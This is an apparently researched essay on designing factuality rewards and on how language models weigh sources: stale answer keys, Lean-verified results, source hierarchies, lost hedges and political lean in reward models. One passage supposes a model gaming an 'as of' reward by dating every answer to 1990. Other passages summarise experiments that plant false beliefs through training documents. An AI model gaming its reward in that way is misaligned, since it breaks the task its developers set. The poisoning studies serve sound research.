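A source can be slow to update and still have high overall accuracy. An encyclopedia with 10,000 claims might have 50 that became false last month. If its editors have updated none of them and every other claim is correct, it is 99.5% accurate overall but 0% accurate on the facts that just changed. Developers who rank sources should therefore measure accuracy on recent changes separately.

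Even specialists fell behind that autumn. Fortnow had written *Open No More* (2026), a post about progress on some open problems, but before it went up OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems, and Fortnow had to add a new introduction. Bill Gasarch, who writes for the same blog, Computational Complexity, published a post on 25 October about when a result is likely to be the best possible. Gasarch updated it 35 days later in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), admitting, "It never occurred to me that 2.25 would be proven optimal."

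### Labels that depend on other labels

One overturned assumption can undermine many other labels. In 1999, two computer scientists conjectured that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers used this conjecture, called the exponential-time hypothesis, to derive limits on many other problems. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

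One derived result was that, if the hypothesis is true, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. That conditional statement is still correct, but it no longer shows how hard the problem is. A verifier's label that left out the "if" has lost its support, but a developer can't tell that from its wording. To find such labels, the developer would need a record of which claims each one relies on.

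New results can also change an expert's confidence in a conjecture that is still open, and a true-or-false label can't record that change. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in the field, fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation and rose to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

### Dates, expiry and live search

The simplest fix is to date both the question and the answer. "Which country had the most people in 2015?" has an answer that won't change. FactCheckQA already shows models the date of each fact-check. Dates work well for office-holders, populations and records, but less well for overturned findings. "In 2021, many researchers expected the exponent to be 2" is true even if the exponent is not 2, but readers usually want to know the exponent itself.

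Developers can also give labels an expiry date. Suppose a fifth of the posts in a list of office-holders change hands each year. After three years without checks, 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the labels are wrong. With a check every three months, the share never rises much above 5%. But expiry dates work only for facts that change at a predictable rate. VP ≠ VNP had been open for more than four decades, so a sensible schedule would have given the label "open" a distant expiry date. Labels like this need checks after events such as a new proof or a retraction notice, as well as scheduled checks.

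Some test makers, including Google's, try to avoid the problem by choosing facts that seem unlikely to change for years. But before October 2026, their raters might well have accepted a question about whether anyone had proved VP ≠ VNP.

Others update a test's answers as the world changes, and FreshQA was an early example. Jiang and colleagues automated this by searching for the current answer at grading time. Their annotators found that 89.5% of a sample of retrieved answers accurately reflected the search results, though the results themselves could be wrong. If about one live answer in ten is wrong, live search improves an answer key only when more than about a tenth of the key's answers are out of date. By the researchers' figures, this is true of time-sensitive questions in all five tests. Live search would probably make an answer key worse for facts that rarely change, such as birthplaces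 and boiling points.

Live search also makes rewards harder to reproduce, because the same answer may pass one day and fail another. Saving the retrieved pages and the date with each verdict would let a developer see whether a change in reward came from the model or the web.

### Training a model to say "as of"

A model's knowledge ends at some date, so it could learn to include that date in answers that may change. "As of mid-2025, the best known limit was about 2.371" is true whenever someone reads it, and the reader can see that there may be a newer result to look for. To reward such an answer fairly, the verifier would have to compare it with a page from mid-2025 instead of a current one.

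A model could easily exploit a careless version of this reward by answering every question "as of 1990", and it would almost never be wrong. The reward should favour the latest date for which the model has good evidence. It should also penalise pointless dates, since "as of 2025, water is made of hydrogen and oxygen" makes a settled fact sound temporary. None of the rewards described so far handles dates this way.

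### When the newer report is wrong

Preferring the newest source would have worked for both November proofs, but it fails when the new report is mistaken. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about quantum computing in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be fallacious. A verifier that always relied on the newest page could have rewarded a model that year for stating that the conjecture was proved, although AI did not prove it until 2026.

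The newest page doesn't always contain the newest information. An article from December 2026, for example, may copy its figures from a textbook published in 2021.

A developer could do better than trusting every new result or waiting for an encyclopedia to cover it, as OpenAI's October release shows. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A verifier that accepted new results only after a successful Lean check would have accepted roughly 325 papers immediately and excluded the three that were withdrawn.

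The check has to cover the right statement, because a program can prove something slightly different from the claim in the paper's title. OpenAI's Lean proof about matrix multiplication covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division. Maier explains that this makes little difference to the exponent, but the 500 million figure comes from the paper's version, so the label for that figure should cite the paper and not the Lean check.

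Outsiders can repeat a check like this without waiting for a reference work. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the site Go Check Yourself reports rebuilding the Lean proof and running it through two checking programs, both of which accepted it. The audit was finished less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) also explained the October method about three weeks after its release.

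Few subjects have a checker like Lean. A developer can look for a government announcement to confirm a new minister, or for a registry entry or a second trial to confirm a drug trial's result. These checks are weaker and may take months, so sometimes the only answers available will be an old one that is probably wrong and a new one that nobody has confirmed. The verifier could then withhold the reward from both, or give full marks only to an answer that reports the new result and its date.

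## Do models learn which sources to trust?

Models learn to trust some sources more than others, but only weakly and often for poor reasons. As it trains, a model can start to learn more from a source whose earlier statements fit the rest of the training data, but a consistent falsehood can fit just as well as the truth. Trained models usually favour a government agency over a stranger on social media, but they barely distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones, and repeating a claim can override the preferences they have.

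If models judged sources well, developers could give them every source without first deciding which ones to trust. Many verifiers already depend on this ability to judge sources when they read search results.

### Learning to trust a random tag

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to trust one source more than another. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. A short line called a definition links the alias to the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is a tag that stands for the source. It is also a random string, so it means nothing to the model at the start.

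The experiment has two stages of training, followed by a test:

1. The model trains on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases. If a definition has the reliable tag, the answers fit it: to the question of what xyz did, the answer is "Queen". If it has the unreliable tag, they don't. One such definition gives "abc" as Socrates, while the answers place abc in the United Kingdom.
2. The model trains on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and sees no questions about them.
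3. The researchers ask about the new aliases and count the answers that fit the definitions.

Nothing in the second stage shows which new definitions to believe. Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), still gave more fitting answers for aliases with the reliable tag. The researchers call this effect implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

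They describe the differences as "small but significant". The differences were larger when they asked for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life. They also found the effect in other models, including the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The effect depends on details that shouldn't matter to a good judge of sources. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, and it wasn't noticeable in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters. It also weakened as the model processed more examples before each adjustment. When the model processed nearly all of them at once, the effect effectively disappeared, though the model then did worse on everything. Most puzzling, when the researchers asked for names, the model had learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag, but it did better on those with a tag it had never seen than on those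 with the reliable tag.

In another version, one tag usually marked correct definitions and the other usually marked wrong ones. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of people, the model absorbed the wrong definitions with that tag more than the correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the wrong definitions. If real training works the same way, models will absorb a trusted publisher's rare errors especially easily.

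The researchers also looked for signs that the model retrieves a definition's tag when it answers. With the standard word order, a simple probe of its internal states could not detect which tag the definition had carried. So the tag seems to affect how training stores the claim, and the model probably doesn't retrieve the claim and then discount it because of its source. If so, it would be hard for a user to change how the model treats a source later.

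In this experiment, "reliable" means consistent with the other training data. The researchers warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source look reliable. They used only artificial data and leave testing on the kind of text real models learn from to future work.

### Telling a model that a document is false

A more direct approach is to label bad documents as false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested this by training models on invented documents, each of which began with a notice that its contents were false. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and recognised the documents as false. But training on the documents still made the models more likely to treat their contents as true. The notices weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods.

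When false documents carry no warning, models trained on them can repeat the false claims almost every time. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false documents and then asked them about the same facts. The models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. The effect on their actions was smaller. In a game that depended on the facts, they chose the option that fit the false claims 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents.

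A warning label may work less well than Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags because a model that sees the label is only told that a document is false, while their model had seen thousands of examples in which the definitions with one tag didn't match the answers.

### Web addresses in training documents

Ordinary pretraining gives a model a meme about Apple's Tim Cook and a biography of him without indicating where each came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

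With this method, a 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average score of one trained in the usual way, using 33% less training text. The average covers ten tests, mostly of common sense and school knowledge.

One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. The model with addresses scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The difference is about 27 questions, and each model was trained only once. Ordinary training on more text and training on text filtered for quality each raised the score to 37.8%. So there is little evidence that the addresses improved truthfulness more than these other changes did.

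The researchers also replaced each address with a meaningless string, so that en.wikipedia.org became something like "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and the average score stayed the same. The benefit apparently came from marking which documents belonged together, which doesn't require the model to recognise Wikipedia's name. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents, or may simply organise what it learns better, without learning how good each group is. Their experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

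The model did associate real web addresses with different kinds of answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Developers can therefore use an address to ask for encyclopedia-like answers, but the model doesn't automatically give its best answer when the prompt names no source.

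Two follow-up studies found that the benefits depend on the prompt. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained models on 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from educational web pages. A model trained with full web addresses matched the ordinary model's average score after 60 billion tokens. But it had a clear advantage only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without them, the two models scored 46.9% and 46.7%.

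Fan and colleagues also tried labelling each document with a quality score from 0 to 5. Such a score is closer to what a developer would want from a source rating, though this one measured educational value, not accuracy. The score brought no clear benefit, and adding it to the address removed the benefit of the address. They also couldn't reproduce the gains from Gao and colleagues' exact method, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

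*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on artificial languages. The researchers generated strings of symbols using various sets of grammar rules and labelled some of the strings with the rules used. Given the first five symbols of a new string and no label, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while a model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, the model trained without labels scored 82% and the one trained with full labels scored 83%.

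The researchers conclude that a model trained with labels becomes worse at working out the missing label from a short prompt. If this holds for ordinary language, it is a problem for chatbots, because people often ask short questions. A question about vaccines could come from a medical site or a conspiracy forum, and the model would have to infer which kind of answer to give from only a few words.

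All three studies mainly measure how efficiently models learn. None tests which version of a fact a model gives after training on two websites that disagree about it.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Pretraining text often contains both right and wrong answers to the same question. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines which answer a model prefers when both are equally common. In the main experiment, small models learned from 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The solutions came without sources, so a preference for the right ones could come only from the solutions themselves.

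Comparing the right answer with a single wrong one can exaggerate this preference. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten wrong answers. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any wrong one, even though the model has only copied the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov therefore calculates the right answer's share of the combined probability of the right answer and every wrong answer that the error-making program could have produced. A model that only copies frequencies scores 50%.

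In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. These are the right answer's shares:

| Parameters | Random errors | Consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model slightly preferred the right answer to random errors. Its score was 59.0%, and would have been 77.6% if the right answer had been compared only with the one wrong answer in the training data. The smaller models' low scores are partly an artifact of the measure, because small models assign a lot of probability to answers that never appeared in training.

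The right answer had no advantage over the answer given by the consistent false rule at any size. Its share was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

When consistent errors outnumbered right answers, the model usually preferred the errors. It preferred the wrong solution in 72% of comparisons when there were three wrong solutions for every two right ones, and in 90% when there were four wrong solutions for every right one.

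Krestnikov found a similar pattern in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. At the largest size, the right answer's share was 56.6% against random errors and 49.3% against a consistent rule. It fell to 43.7% when the error depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the model could learn. The model may have shifted towards the false pattern or only become less sure of the right answer, and the saved results can't show which.

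The title reflects an interpretation that Krestnikov has since partly withdrawn. The first version of the paper argued that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress. One correct rule covers many problems, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. A more complicated set of false rules should therefore put the false answers at a greater disadvantage. As predicted, when the number of false rules rose from one to two, the model's preference for the right answer rose from 47% of comparisons to 79%, but only because the model divided the probability it gave to wrong answers between the two rules. The right answer's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

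In the revised paper, Krestnikov withdraws the claims that the preference grows with the complexity of the false rules, that consistent errors do better than the truth, and that the preference appears in models of every size. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not a mechanism they measured.

Even the narrower conclusion has an exception, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain. When a simple false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, the right answer's share was 55.6% for the 86-million-parameter model.

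Nearly all of this evidence comes from small mathematical data sets, and the paper makes no claims about commercial models. In the one test with ordinary text, Krestnikov replaced each name in paragraphs from Wikipedia with another, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

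If large models behave similarly, pretraining may partly filter out scattered mistakes, such as wrong birthdays on poorly checked websites. It won't filter out popular misconceptions or coordinated propaganda. Truth discovery methods also fail on shared errors like these.

### Governments, newspapers and repetition

After training, models often read several documents before they answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how a document's named source affects whether a model follows it. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and events. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to pick one version. The researchers also made up the sources, so the models couldn't rely on a real newspaper's reputation.

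The researchers measured a model's preference for a source by how much the probability of that source's answer changed when the sources were named. For example, if a model gives the first table's answer a probability of 50% without names, and 65% when the first table is attributed to a government agency and the second to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers presented each pair of tables in both orders because models also favour answers by position.

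The models' choices formed a fairly consistent hierarchy, with government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. All of them also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed this ranking. In each of these tests, a government agency contradicted social media users:

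| How the social media claim appears | What the models do |
|---|---|
| In two tables from two different users | All 13 prefer the users' claim |
| In one table that names both users | They keep their preference for the government |
| In two identical tables from the same user | All 13 prefer the repeated claim |

Truth discovery with copy detection would count a second user as added evidence and discount a repeated table. The models did nearly the opposite. Repeating one user's table shifted their preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, while adding a second user's name to a single table shifted them by only 6.

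Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. The researchers then fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give the same answer probabilities with repeated tables as the original model gave without repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repeating an unsourced claim that conflicted with a government one from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The only sources in its training were newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement extended to kinds of source it had not been trained on.

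This training makes a model's existing preferences more stable, whether or not they are good. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the hierarchy they found, and point out that powerful groups can capture institutions. The experiment also made models choose immediately between two equally plausible answers, so models that reason first or recognise an implausible claim might do better.

### Recognising a bad source and copying it anyway

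Models can often identify the better source when asked. *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines whether models act on that knowledge. GPT-4o wrote documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. In one pair, the encyclopedia gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalls $9.5 billion.

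Each document came with a web address, and the instructions told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The researchers set three tasks. These are the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good source, if there was one, was *Britannica*:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the bad source has an answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
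| Give the good source's answer when the two conflict | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Write a summary without using the bad source | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They were much better at choosing between two conflicting answers, which shows they could tell the sources apart. But o3 almost always repeated the fan fiction when nothing else was available, and used it in nearly half of its summaries. Larger models in the same family weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

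In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and not a factual source. It then drafted a sentence about grants that was supported only by the fan fiction story, and its final summary included the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

Similar problems appeared with real news articles. The researchers paired reports from Reuters with articles from unreliable sites and inserted a small contradiction, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Gemini's error rate was 24%, compared with an average of 9.3% on the invented documents. Many of these errors were "I don't know" answers. When the researchers asked why, Gemini typically responded that the documents conflicted and that Reuters was more trustworthy.

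When a verifier used for factuality rewards finds only one page on an obscure claim, it is in the same position as the models in the first task. If it behaves as they did, it will accept whatever is on the page, even if it has been told to be wary of bad sources.

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest pretraining with web addresses as a possible remedy. This seems worth trying, but Gao and colleagues' results with meaningless strings give some reason for doubt, because a model can benefit from addresses without learning which sites are accurate.

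### How far models move towards a source

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used real news sites instead of broad types of source. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year. They then told the model that a named site had given an answer, which was the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability ratings, and the researchers assigned the claims to them at random.

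If *P*₁ is the model's first answer, *P*₂ its second, *C* the claim and *T* the truth, then the size of the update and the improvement on offer are

update = |*P*₁ − *P*₂|

improvement = |*P*₁ − *T*| − |*C* − *T*|

Suppose the truth is 100 and the model first answers 150. A claim of 100 offers an improvement of 50, while a claim of 200 offers −50 because it is further from the truth than the model's answer. Source discernment is the rank correlation of the update's size with the site's reliability, and truth discernment is its rank correlation with the improvement the claim offers. Both run from −1 to 1, and a model that updates at random scores 0. A third measure, correct defence, is how often a model keeps a right answer when it sees a wrong claim.

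Results for five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

Newer and larger models were generally better at resisting false claims and accepting helpful ones, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. A site's popularity influenced them more than its reliability did, though both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). The newest model in the study was GPT-5, and developers have since released several generations of better models, which may be somewhat better at recognizing reliable sites.

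The correlations might be low partly because the questions use very different scales. A small shift in a national income is a larger number than a huge shift in a class size. But the researchers also compared how far the models moved on the same question when the same claim came from two different sites. The models moved further towards the claim from the more reliable site in only 51% to 52% of these comparisons, so the different scales don't fully explain the low correlations.

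A more serious objection is that a model with a right answer should ignore a wrong claim from any site, however reliable. Such a model would show no source discernment even though it was behaving well. This may partly explain GPT-5's low score, but it doesn't explain the low scores of models that gave up nearly half of their right answers.

To find the cause, the researchers asked the models to rate each site before answering again. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, so they were somewhat accurate. But the correlation between a model's own ratings and its updates was only 0.46. The models therefore rated some sites inaccurately and made limited use of their ratings when updating their answers. Asking for a rating first helped, but the correlation between the updates and the sites' actual reliability was still only 0.09.

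These results are consistent with the clear hierarchy that Schuster and colleagues found. Their models compared different kinds of source, and the names "Civil Registry" and "@GrantedMortal7505" already suggest which is more official. Two news sites can have equally respectable names but very different records for accuracy, and the models in these results made little use of that difference.

### Leaving the judgement to the model

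A developer who lets a verifier decide which pages to believe still ends up with a source hierarchy that nobody chose. The hierarchy depends on what kind of institution published a page, how popular the publisher is, and how often the same text appears. For example, the binary reward's verifier reads eight passages at once, and three copies of the same error could outweigh one accurate passage from a health agency. Developers could guard against this simply by merging copies into one passage and listing all the sources above it. When Schuster and colleagues did this, the models kept their original preferences.

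It makes sense to leave some of the judgement to models, because no list of sources can cover every website, and a model that knows a subject can reject an absurd claim from a normally reliable page. But Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models used new information best on the sets of questions they already answered most accurately. Developers most need outside sources for obscure or recent facts, where a model's own judgement is likely to be weakest.

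Rating the sources and applying the ratings may work better as separate steps. A model could propose a rating for each source in each subject, people could check the ratings that matter most, and an ordinary program could use them to weigh the evidence. The program would apply the ratings every time, which the models failed to do. It should give weak sources less weight instead of removing them, since a filter can also remove the pages that contain the answer. None of these studies has used such a system as a training reward.

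Developers could also try to teach source judgement directly, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with their tags, by training a model on many claims from each publisher, together with checked answers, until it absorbed more from the publishers that were usually right. But the model would learn to trust whichever publishers agreed with the checked answers. If the answers on diet came from one health agency, publishers that shared that agency's views would seem reliable, so whoever chose the agency would also determine how the model ranked publishers.

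## What does a fixed ranking of sources teach a model to treat as settled?

A fixed ranking of sources probably teaches a model to state the top source's answers as settled, even where other good sources disagree. It may also change the model's answers on subjects the training didn't cover, but the evidence for that is indirect. No experiment so far has compared two models that differ only in the ranking used to train them.

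The worry is easiest to test as an argument in four steps:

1. Where sources conflict, the ranking selects one answer.
2. The reward favours stating that answer without qualification.
3. The model carries what it has learned over to questions that weren't in its training.
4. Users then meet one view as though it were fact.

### When a ranking hides a dispute

A fixed ranking of sources teaches a model, almost by definition, to treat the top source's answer as settled when sources disagree. The exception is when the top source describes the dispute. If Wikipedia ranks first and its article describes two reviews of moderate drinking that reached opposite conclusions, a model that picks a side contradicts Wikipedia.

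A ranking hides a dispute when the top source presents only one side. Health agencies often present one side for good reason, because people who want to know how long to keep cooked rice need a single number of days. A developer who ranks agencies above encyclopedias will therefore get a single answer more often than one who does the reverse.

### How qualifiers get lost

If every label comes from one side of a dispute, squared-error training rewards complete certainty. Training on human preferences pushes in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which learn from people's choices to score answers during training. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a wrong answer lowered its score in all five models. When the phrase came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing that answer over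 a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

This bias seems fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found and removed a direction in the reward models' internal numbers that corresponds to hedging. The models then preferred plain answers on questions they could rank correctly and hedged answers on those they ranked incorrectly.

Models also drop qualifiers when they restate a source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that turned a result about a particular group into a general claim, changed it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into advice. One paper reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called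 the drug an effective and safe treatment option for this group.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion of this kind. These are the numbers for the models' summaries of the same abstracts:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

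Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals, so the problem isn't inevitable. Peters and Chin-Yee also report that summaries by several models were nearly five times as likely as expert-written ones to generalise, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates differences between common events. For example, Llama's 89% against 20% is a 32-fold difference in odds, though the share is only four and a half times as large.

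*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including newer ones, on single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. One report listed a lung disease among several possible explanations for a feature of a scan, and a paraphrase by Qwen3 named the disease as the cause. Depending on the model, between 30% and 49% of outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the source, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. People agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so the exact rates are uncertain.

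Hedges are also becoming rarer in some of the sources. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may" and "suggest" in the abstracts of machine-learning papers and found 22.8% fewer per thousand words after language models came into wide use. The count can't prove that the models caused the drop. But a developer who uses recent papers as a reference source may be training on claims that are already hedged less than those in older papers.

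These studies support the second step, although none of them trained a model on a ranking. They suggest that a top-ranked source's careful wording will often disappear unless the verifier checks for it.

### Training on facts and scoring politics

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of whether factual training spreads to other subjects. Earlier work had found that fine-tuned models lean left, but ordinary fine-tuning aims at helpfulness, harmlessness and truth at once. To try to isolate truth, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then had them score political statements.

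They used four sets of true and false statements:

- TruthfulQA, on popular misconceptions;
- FEVER, on people and things in Wikipedia;
- SciQ, on school science;
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study, such as "orangutans are great apes".

The researchers searched by keyword and checked by hand, and found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. They removed it, including SciQ's 35 items on climate change. They then trained three sizes of the open model Pythia on each dataset and repeated each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data.

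For the political test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one says employers should decide.

In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences, also leaned left.

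The count of 11 out of 12 makes the result look stronger than it is. If the 12 combinations were independent and equally likely to lean left or right, 11 or more would lean left only about 0.3% of the time. But they share three base models and one set of political statements, so a quirk in one of the models or in the statements could affect many combinations at once.

The lean also varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues' regression gives an overall lean and an adjustment for each topic, and adding the two gives these differences for the models trained on facts:

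| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Minimum wage | −0.014 |
| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 |

By this calculation, the left-leaning side came out ahead on ten of the 15 topics, in some cases only barely. The reversals on tax and the death penalty are hard to explain if the models simply learned to treat left-leaning positions as correct.

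### Why did the models lean left?

One explanation is that left-leaning statements are more often true. This could matter for climate change, where one side's statements may fit the science better. It can't explain much about paid family leave, since whether the law should require it is mainly a question of values.

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 878 published economic findings. Supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results on each, and one side's expectation had proved correct. On average, the models identified 70.3% of the findings that favoured intervention and 59.8% of those that favoured markets. Seventeen models did better on the pro-intervention findings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the pro-market ones. The gap barely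 shrank when the researchers matched the two sets of findings for difficulty.

If factual accuracy were the only reason models leaned left, they should be equally accurate on facts that favour the right. But guessing could also produce some of this gap in accuracy. The pro-intervention side was correct in 57.7% of the findings, so a model that has to guess will be right most often if it picks that side, and its errors will then fall mostly on pro-market findings.

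Style could also explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both use "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler program that looks only at sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, so style may well explain the result there. It did not reproduce the lean on the other three sets, which account for nine of the 12 combinations, though such a program could miss subtler differences in tone.

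The machine-written pairs may also be uneven. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that public transport should be accessible and affordable, while the right-leaning one is that it should get as little investment as possible and people should rely on their own cars. Few conservatives would put their position that way. Fulay and colleagues read samples and found no statements on the wrong side, but a statement on the correct side can still represent it poorly. A small model they used as a check also classified the right-leaning statements as conservative with less confidence than it classified the left-leaning ones as liberal.

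Of the possible explanations, a lean already present in Pythia would worry me least as a flaw in the experiment and most as a fact about training.

 

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled The Pile, Pythia's training text, and found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across several models, the positions in the training text correlated strongly with those the models took (0.88 on average). For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because the model gave so many invalid answers.

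Reward models inherit values from the pretrained models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even when the reward models were trained on identical data. A reward model could inherit a political lean from Pythia in the same way, although the values in this study aren't left or right.

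Evidence on the political lean of base models is mixed. Fulay and colleagues cite work that found them further right than fine-tuned models, whereas *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations mostly lean left, though more mildly than those of chatbots. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training on truth produces more or less bias than training on something else. Their experiment therefore shows that factual training data don't guarantee a politically neutral reward model, but not that the factual training caused the lean.

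### From a narrow subject to a wider outlook

Later experiments give better evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, with right-leaning answers in one version and left-leaning answers in another. All the answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose, and none mentioned parties or politicians.

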